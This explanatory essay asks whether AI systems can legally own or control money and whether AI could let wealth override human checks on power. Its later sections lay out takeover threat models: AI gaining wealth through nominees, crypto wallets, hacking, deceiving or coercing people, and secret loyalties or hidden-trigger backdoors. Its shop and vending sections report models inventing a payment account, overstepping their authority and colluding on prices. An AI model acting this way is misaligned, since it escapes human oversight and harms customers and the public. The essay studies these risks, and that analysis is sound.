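Most of Khodorkovsky's fortune consisted of legal claims, which Russian officials could freeze and transfer. An AI system can't hold such claims, because neither American nor European law treats it as a legal person. Whatever it earns belongs to somebody else. Software can still make decisions about money, and in experiments it is getting better at earning it. But in the best-documented cases, people could always stop the spending or keep the proceeds.

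### Why property needs a legal person

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties, including human beings and companies. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* explains that companies can own property, sign contracts and be liable for harm, though they can't vote.

Suppose a program designs posters and sells $50,000 worth of them online. The money goes into its developer's bank account, because a bank needs a customer who can sue and be sued. If a buyer refuses to pay, the developer has to sue. If a poster copies someone else's work, the artist will sue the developer, not the program.

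Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract that no human has looked at. But the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs.

The developer can't leave the program money in her will either. American law lets people set money aside for a pet, but a human trustee holds it and a court can intervene. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog in 2007, and a judge cut it to $2 million.

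This barrier depends on a political choice. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant theory among legal scholars, which holds that a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. Under this theory, a legislature could make almost anything a legal person.

### States that have ruled it out

Legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four states have passed one, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho was the first, and its law, the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), forbids granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI, land, plants or the weather. The early debates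 were mostly about animals and the environment, with AI almost an afterthought.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's laws. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and machines from its own definition. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records the votes as 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists companies' appointment of robots as chief executives among the sponsors' reasons.

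AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans, but Liebman points out that North Dakota's only defines "person" for use in other laws. Tennessee's appears to do the same. Such a definition prevents a program from claiming a right that a statute gives to every "person", but it doesn't expressly forbid a court to recognise AI personhood on other grounds.

Other states have considered bans. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but the bill stalled in the state's Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A more specific bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would make their human owners or developers responsible for any harm (Fox News, *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive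 ban on marrying AI systems*).

These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no such rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. A later legislature could repeal them, and an animal rights group has challenged Utah's law in court.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and some feared that manufacturers would use the status to escape liability. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems should not have legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the people and companies that supply or use the systems.

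Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should have limited rights to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. A fine can't deter a system that has no money, but it might deter one that needs money for its goals. Owning property would let a system accumulate wealth, which AI Frontiers acknowledges is a danger. The argument for these rights also assumes that courts could find and seize the assets.

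### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that software might not need personhood of its own because it could use a company's. His article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, is about the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members.

In Bayern's scheme, a founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member. She signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, committing the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and then she resigns. If the company survives her departure, it is still a legal person with its own property, and no member is left to overrule the program. The program, though not itself a legal person, would then have most of the practical powers of one.

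Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the model law behind many of them lets the operating agreement override this rule. Matthew Scherer argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would be unlikely to accept this reading of laws written for companies with human owners. Lynn LoPucki agreed with Bayern about the law and found that alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he doubted that states would close the gap, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register.

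No court is known to have upheld such a company. An ordinary corporation would work less well, because Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a bank and suppliers willing to deal with it, and a court could freeze its assets like anyone else's.

The state bans may not stop his scheme, because the legal person would be the company, not the program. AI Frontiers notes that the bans leave open whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates.

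### What AI shopkeepers have earned

A program would also have to be good at business. In 2025 Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, to have a version of its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money. Claudius failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

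Newer models did better in the second phase, partly because Anthropic made them check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business rarely had a losing week and opened branches in New York and London, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025). But people still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the models from bad deals. The business might have lost money if it had needed to pay for all this help.

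Claudius never controlled the money. Anthropic gave it no means of paying suppliers, so that it would check with a human before every purchase. It offered one employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, less than California's minimum wage, but a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. It also nearly agreed to fix the price of a future onion delivery, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. If the deal had gone ahead, the companies behind the shop would have faced any legal trouble.

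Other people could also talk the model out of its stock. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tested a version in their newsroom in late 2025 and persuaded it to give away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5. They also forged documents from a company board. The business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Unlike the model, a human shopkeeper who is swindled can sue.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. Some suppliers cheat and some deliveries never arrive. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the money left at the end, averaged over five attempts. By Andon Labs' figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but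 this is not a score that a person has achieved.

In a competitive version reported in August 2026, three models ran rival vending machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This balance can't be compared directly with the earlier scores because the models were competing for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The others had no way to enforce the agreement, just as a donor can't enforce a politician's promise.

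The simulation gives each model an account to spend from, so it measures how well the model earns money but doesn't test whether it could gain control of money in the first place. The results also can't show how a model would manage a large fortune. Turning $500 into $8,000 is a sixteenfold gain, but a vending machine's sales are too limited to produce the same growth from a much larger sum.

### Truth Terminal's cryptocurrency

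The chatbot account Truth Terminal attracted far more money than Claudius did. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, set it up on X in 2024 using a language model he had trained on his own conversations with AI. Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October someone else created a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, based on one of the account's running jokes, and people sent some of the coins to the account's digital wallet. The account promoted the currency, whose total market value passed $1 billion within weeks. The wallet's coins were worth millions of dollars on paper, and newspapers called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

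The currency later lost more than 90% of its peak value. Truth Terminal, like the companies that lobbied for the 2004 tax holiday, is famous because it succeeded. It shows that a chatbot can attract speculators' money, but not that another chatbot could expect to do the same.

Ayrey controlled the wallet, and at least at first he decided which of the chatbot's drafts to publish. He also planned a foundation to look after the chatbot's assets until an AI system could legally own them. The chatbot's status as an "AI millionaire" therefore depended on Ayrey's willingness to treat the money as belonging to it.

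Cryptocurrency weakens one barrier to an AI system controlling money. A bank acts on the instructions of a customer it has identified, but any person or program with a wallet's private key, a secret number, can move the coins in it, even without legally owning them. The program still has to run on someone's computer, and the computer's owner could switch it off or copy the key. The owner therefore has power over the program's fortune similar to that of whoever commands the police, who can seize a billionaire's.

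### When the program hires people

A program has to find a person to deliver a parcel or photograph a shop window. Several websites now let AI agents, programs that can take actions such as sending messages and placing orders, hire people for these jobs. The best known is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates, and agents can book them or advertise tasks.

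Hundreds of thousands of people signed up, far more than there were jobs. A Wired reporter who signed up soon after the launch earned nothing in two days, and much of the work he found was publicity for AI start-ups. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but the job turned out to be a marketing stunt.

These sites show that an agent can pay people to work, but not that it can earn money. Somebody has to give the agent its instructions and a source of funds, and that person can withdraw both. The jobs are also small, such as delivering flowers for $110, and do not show that people would sign a lease or run a political campaign for an agent.

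### The person who signs

To rent an office or buy shares, a program would need a person or company to do it in their own name. People sometimes have nominees hold property for them too. If a nominee keeps the property, the real owner can usually sue, provided the arrangement was lawful. The owner can also confront the nominee in person, ask friends for help or ruin the nominee's reputation. A program might be able to ruin a reputation, but it can't sue, so it couldn't enforce its bargain with the nominee even if both had innocent aims.

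Suppose a program earns $10,000 a month through a company in a man's name, and he keeps $1,000 of it for signing whatever the program sends him. If he discounts future income at 1 percent a month, this arrangement is worth about $100,000 to him today. Once the company has saved more than $100,000, he would do better to take the savings and end the arrangement.

Monthly payments can keep a nominee honest while the program's savings are small, much as they helped Montesinos keep his legislators in line, but they work less well for a fortune. By the same calculation, the program would have to pay its nominee about $10 million a month to keep him from taking $1 billion. A nominee who believed in the program's aims might accept much less, but the program would lose its fortune if he stopped believing in them.

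The nominee would also owe tax on the company's profits and might face prison for its crimes. If the money went into American politics, the bans on foreign money and on giving in another person's name could apply to him too. He would want more pay for taking these risks, and he could escape some of them by reporting the program to the police.

### Which barriers are firm?

The lack of a legal right to own property is the firmest barrier, because only a legislature or a court can remove it, however good a program becomes at business. Until one does, a program can't own land or shares in its own right or sue anyone who cheats it.

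The barriers to an AI controlling money in practice depend more on enforcement. If a company's only director approves everything a program proposes, the company looks much like any other from outside. A program with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend until somebody notices and stops it. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without any legal status. The AI would still depend on people who could betray it and on computers that somebody else owned, unless it could deceive or coerce those people.

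None of this does much to restrain the human owners of AI systems. They are legal persons, so they own what their programs earn. Suppose a hedge fund's trading program makes $100 million. The fund's partners could put their share into a Senate race the next day. An identical program with no owner would have to find someone to hold the money for it without keeping it. Ohio's bill would make owners liable for the harm their systems cause, but it would let them keep the profits.

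An owner may also let a program decide how to spend his fortune. If he approves every proposal because the last hundred made him richer, the program has a great deal of influence over him, perhaps close to control. The bans on AI personhood don't prevent this, because the money is his. He can overrule the program whenever he likes, but may see no reason to while the profits continue.

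## Would AI remove the limits that people place on money?

Most of the limits on what money can buy come from people. Voters stop reading leaflets, officials take a donation and then vote as they please, and soldiers wait to see which side is winning. Some writers on AI expect these limits to weaken once machines can do the work that people are now paid to do.

The evidence partly supports the idea that AI would remove these limits. AI already changes more opinions in text conversations than expert human persuaders do, but campaigns struggle to get voters to have those conversations. Machines that could replace soldiers and officials would matter far more, though they would probably help people who already command a state before they helped people who are rich but do not.

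### From earning money to taking power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the best-known versions of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he lists six abilities that would especially help an AI trying to take over the world. One is economic productivity, which would let the AI make money to fund the takeover. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking and technological research.

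Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a superpower in economic productivity would earn more than all the companies on Earth put together, so we can learn almost nothing about his scenario from the profits of a simulated vending machine.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Training a human-level system would take far more computing power than running it, so by the estimates he uses, whoever trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year on the same computers. The copies could earn money as engineers, scientists or traders to pay for more computers and more copies. He thinks their economy could grow at least as big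 as the human one.

He asks readers to assume that the systems would coordinate against humanity, because his essay is about whether they could win, not whether they would try. The estimate of their earnings is too high. The first copies might earn an engineer's salary, but that salary would fall as millions more offered the same work.

Another argument is that AI would let money buy results more directly. Today a rich person has to hire talented people, who are rare, hard for an outsider to recognise and often more attached to their own projects than to pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX is far ahead. If AI could do such work, a rich person could run as many copies of the best engineer as they could afford. Everyone else would lose the bargaining power they have from being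 able to withhold their labour.

Some problems are also hard to solve by paying people. *Three Notions of “Power”* gives the example of reversing human ageing. Sufficiently capable AI might let people buy solutions to such problems too.

This argument is stronger for rockets than for elections. Musk and Michael Bloomberg could already afford almost any campaign strategist they wanted. They lacked votes, and people do not vote for a candidate because the campaign has a better strategist.

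In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, which spreads power through society. They argue that if machines could replace all these people and obey only the ruler, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

### Why the owners might lose power anyway

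Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of European landowners held most of their countries' productive wealth and dominated their governments. Over the next century or two they lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence. They held the old kind of capital, land, and much of the growth went to new firms that they did not own. This happened even though factories and railways needed huge investments, which should have favoured the rich.

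Some writers expect human owners of capital to suffer the same fate in an AI economy, even if the law keeps protecting their property. Nobody can buy a share of every promising new firm. Investors also know less about a business than its managers do, and they would know even less if AI systems ran it too fast for humans to follow.

Suppose the original owners start with all the wealth, and their share falls by a tenth each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, the economy is 1,024 times as large and they own about 35 percent of it. They are about 350 times as rich as before, but others now own most of the economy. If power depends on relative wealth, the original owners have lost much of their power.

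The comparison with landowners applies best to people whose wealth is in land or ordinary companies. Musk owns much of an AI developer, and the shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic also already hold the new kind of capital. They are closer to the factory owners than to the landowners, at least until a newer kind of capital emerges.

States might also tax or seize the wealth. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worries about a trading program that gathers trillions of dollars and so gives its owners great power. Another replies that the world would close its stock markets permanently before it let one trader dominate them.

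The historical evidence for that confidence is mixed. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have come from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from peaceful reform. California's voters rejected a wealth tax on billionaires in 2026. But Russia took Yukos without a war or a revolution, and a government that controls its courts can take one fortune much more easily than a democracy can tax every large fortune.

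### AI against champion debaters

Campaign spending has diminishing returns partly because later leaflets repeat what earlier ones said. A chatbot can answer each voter's own objections, so it might keep changing minds after an advertisement has stopped doing so.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants from an online survey platform. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader moved opinions than the control conversation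 did.

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift towards the proposal (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | | 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the ten proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

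The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could write and how fast. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the two were about equally persuasive.

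In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by just under 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

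Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the share who signed was 19.7 percentage points higher than in a control group. But the approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to act than to convert its opponents' supporters.

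### Would it work in an election?

Participants in these experiments were paid for their time, and in the debating experiments a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. No opponent answered the AI's claims, whereas voters hear from both sides, can rely on party labels, and may have weeks to forget a conversation before they vote. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a question about housing policy may still choose the same candidate.

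Other researchers have tested whether AI can change how people intend to vote. AFP's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, among participants who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported, about one in ten in Canada and Poland switched after the conversation, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, warned that voting intentions are not the same as votes. The smaller American effect fits the evidence that television advertising has the least effect in presidential races.

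A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that earlier chatbots were about as persuasive as videos when people had to pay attention to both. In one experiment, both still moved opinion by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The researchers then spent about $200 on social media advertisements inviting people to chat, which led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including computing. If a conversation adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning someone over, winning one vote takes 20 conversations and costs about $74.

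Recruiting through a paid survey platform would cut the cost to $48 a vote, but the platform had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that online video advertising cost $100 a vote, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But they assumed that the videos' effect would be only 1 percent as large outside the experiment, the lowest estimate they collected from 12 experts, and they did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. With the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, video advertising would cost about $7 a vote. That is implausibly low compared with television advertising, but the chatbot figure is probably too low as well.

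Newer models may be worth more to a campaign. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared several with standard campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

Several American campaigns used AI to text voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, sent 23,000 messages, and that about 400 people had a conversation with the chatbot. If each conversation raised support by 5 percentage points on average, that would be about 20 votes. Vector Political, a firm that runs chatbots for Democrats, told CBS News it had sent more than 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations, which by the same calculation would be about 1,750 votes spread over many races.

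A rich donor could pay voters to talk to the chatbot, much as Musk paid people to sign a petition. If he paid a million people $50 each and every conversation had the full effect, he would win 50,000 votes at $1,000 each. He could start with people who would do it for less, but once they ran out, each additional vote would cost more. AI may therefore make each conversation much more effective without removing diminishing returns, because voters' attention is still scarce.

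### When both sides have the same system

In Tullock's lottery, if two candidates each spend $10 million, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If AI makes one candidate's dollars ten times as effective, her chance rises to 91 percent. If her opponent gets the same system, each candidate's chance returns to 50 percent, and the companies that sell the system benefit most.

Even a monopoly on the better system might not help her much if money has little effect on who wins. In the low-return version of the model, a tenfold advantage would raise her chance of winning from 50 percent to only 50.6 percent.

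So far nobody has a monopoly on AI persuasion. The persuasion experiments used commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and firms offer AI texting to campaigns of both parties. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying* (2026) reports that experts think Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats. But Convos, one of the texting firms, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026, and in a market like that a lead may not last more than one election. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, who can already afford human persuaders.

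The companies that build the models may gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both parties depend on the same few systems, a company could influence the result by deciding which positions its model can be used to argue for.

A supplier also has less trouble getting people to talk than a campaign does, since campaigns have to text or pay strangers to get their attention. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but did compare the candidates for him.

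OpenAI says it monitors its models to keep their answers politically neutral. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that outsiders can't easily check for bias because companies don't disclose how they train their models or choose sources. The evidence reviewed here doesn't show that any AI supplier has tried to swing an election. A supplier that did would risk losing customers to competitors, unless those competitors all leaned the same way or nobody noticed.

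Karnofsky raises a different problem with relying on rivals. Competing systems can keep each other in check only if they serve competing people. If the systems had their own goals and coordinated, having many of them would not protect anyone.

### Machines that can't ask for more

A hired person can take the money and not do the job. The colonel in the earlier example would want a huge reward to join a coup that would probably fail. A machine that obeyed its operator would not need that reward, and its actions would not depend on what the other colonels did.

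Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a singular loyalty. They imagine an army that replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis with a rival country. The robots' designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. If the head of state orders a coup, some robots might obey, while many human soldiers would have refused or stayed in barracks. Strikes and protests would also be less effective if machines could keep the economy running.

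Forethought's report cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 if factories produced many more of them. At $1, running 10,000 robots day and night would cost about $88 million a year, less than half of what Musk spent on one Senate race. At $18, it would cost about $1.6 billion. The estimates are for general-purpose robots that can't yet do most human jobs, and fighting machines would cost more. But a very rich person could afford the running costs at either rate, so price is unlikely to prevent a private robot army.

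A rich man who wanted robot guards would still have to get them from somebody. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that developers could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to obey their buyer but serve someone else when it matters. Researchers have already built language models that behave well in tests but differently when a hidden trigger appears. If the robots were secretly loyal to their manufacturer, the rich man would be in the same position as the merchant whose armed guards could empty his strongroom. He couldn't buy the robots' loyalty with more money, because the manufacturer would control them.

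Owning the manufacturer would solve that problem only if he could trust its engineers, or the AI systems that had replaced them. Those systems might also have goals that nobody intended. If they did, his bargain would be unenforceable, because neither a court nor a bonus would make the systems do what he wanted.

Bargains with politicians would change less, because human senators could still break their promises to donors. AI could cheaply monitor what thousands of officials say and do, which would help a donor who pays in instalments, as Vladimiro Montesinos did in Peru. But it could not reveal how anyone voted in a properly run secret ballot.

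All this depends on AI becoming far more capable than it is today, and on armies and governments choosing to replace people with it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Under both rules, anyone planning a coup would still need to win over more than one party, as they do now with human soldiers.

### A trillion dollars against an army

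Until machines replace soldiers and police, a fortune's safety depends on the people who command those forces. Some private fortunes are now comparable in size to government spending. The amounts below are approximate, and the two government figures are rough orders of magnitude.

| | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk's fortune | about $950 billion | Mostly shares, which he can sell only once |
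| OpenAI's revenue | near $70 billion a year, unconfirmed | Sales, before costs |
| Anthropic's revenue | over $65 billion a year, unconfirmed | Sales, before costs |
| Georgia's government budget | about $10 billion a year | Mostly taxes |
| US defence spending | $900 billion to $1 trillion a year | Taxes and borrowing |

The figure for Musk follows from Barrett's calculation that Musk's $474 million of midterm spending was about 0.05 percent of his wealth. The revenue figures come from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Both articles relied on unnamed sources, and their figures are what each company would take in over a year at its latest pace.

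Musk's fortune on paper would cover 95 years of spending by Georgia's government, or about one year of spending on the American armed forces, but he could not raise that much cash. Selling a large part of his shares would push down their price, create a large tax bill and weaken his control of the companies. If he sold a tenth of them without moving the price, he would have about $95 billion before tax, enough for a little over a month of American defence spending.

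The AI companies' revenue is closer to cash, but they have to spend much of it on computers and staff. Each company's reported sales are several times Georgia's budget. Yet Georgia's government has police and courts, and it can collect taxes again next year, whereas OpenAI's customers can leave.

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Heads of state and military officials already command force, and the project leaders control the technology. Someone who only owns shares in an AI company has neither. He might gain control of the technology by using his votes to replace the company's managers, but the government could freeze his shares first, as Russia did with Khodorkovsky's.

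AI could even make it easier for governments to seize private wealth. A government could use it to trace hidden assets and watch a rich opponent, and would need fewer officials willing to carry out the seizure. The effect on coups is less certain. A coup that used a machine army would need fewer people to agree to it, but the army's software could also block orders from anyone without authority, while no general can guarantee that human troops would refuse them.

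A company might escape this if a government needed it too much to punish it. The US government's reliance on Musk's rockets seems to have protected his contracts in 2025, and a state that ran its army on one company's AI would depend on that company far more. But the government might take over the company, since that dependence would give it a strong reason to.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers a much more distant case, in which a country or company takes control of resources in space. It might then have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth and could come to dominate everyone else without fighting. The paper suggests restricting claims to these resources, perhaps including bans on owning them. The restrictions would have to be in place before anyone made such claims, because they may be impossible to enforce against someone that rich.

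### Would a very capable AI need money at all?

Limits on money restrain an AI only if it has to pay for what it wants. Four of Bostrom's other five abilities could help it get things without paying. An AI that hacked well enough could steal computers and money, and one that manipulated people well enough could get their help for free. Technological research might give it weapons that nobody was selling. Improving its own intelligence could make it better at the other three.

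Karnofsky similarly expects AI systems could find human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well later, and could misuse computers that companies were already running for them. Money would be useful in such a scenario but not necessary. The routes to a coup that Forethought describes also depend mainly on new weapons, hacking or the obedience of machines that an army has already bought.

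This objection is sound, because evidence that billionaires lose elections and hired soldiers betray their employers doesn't show that a highly capable AI would be harmless. But the other routes have obstacles too. Human allies can change their minds or inform the police, whether an AI wins them over with money or promises. Stolen computers still need electricity, and their owners may notice the theft.

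*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He points out that an elephant has a much bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. Karnofsky's argument avoids some of this criticism because it is based on the number of systems rather than their intelligence. It still depends on hundreds of millions of copies being able to coordinate in secret while people relied on them for work and had strong reasons to check what they were doing.

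The limits on money therefore matter less the more capable the system is. An AI that was only somewhat better than people at business would need to rent computers, pay workers and keep its bank accounts open, so freezing its money could stop it. One that could break into any computer would not need to rent them, so freezing its money would hardly affect it.
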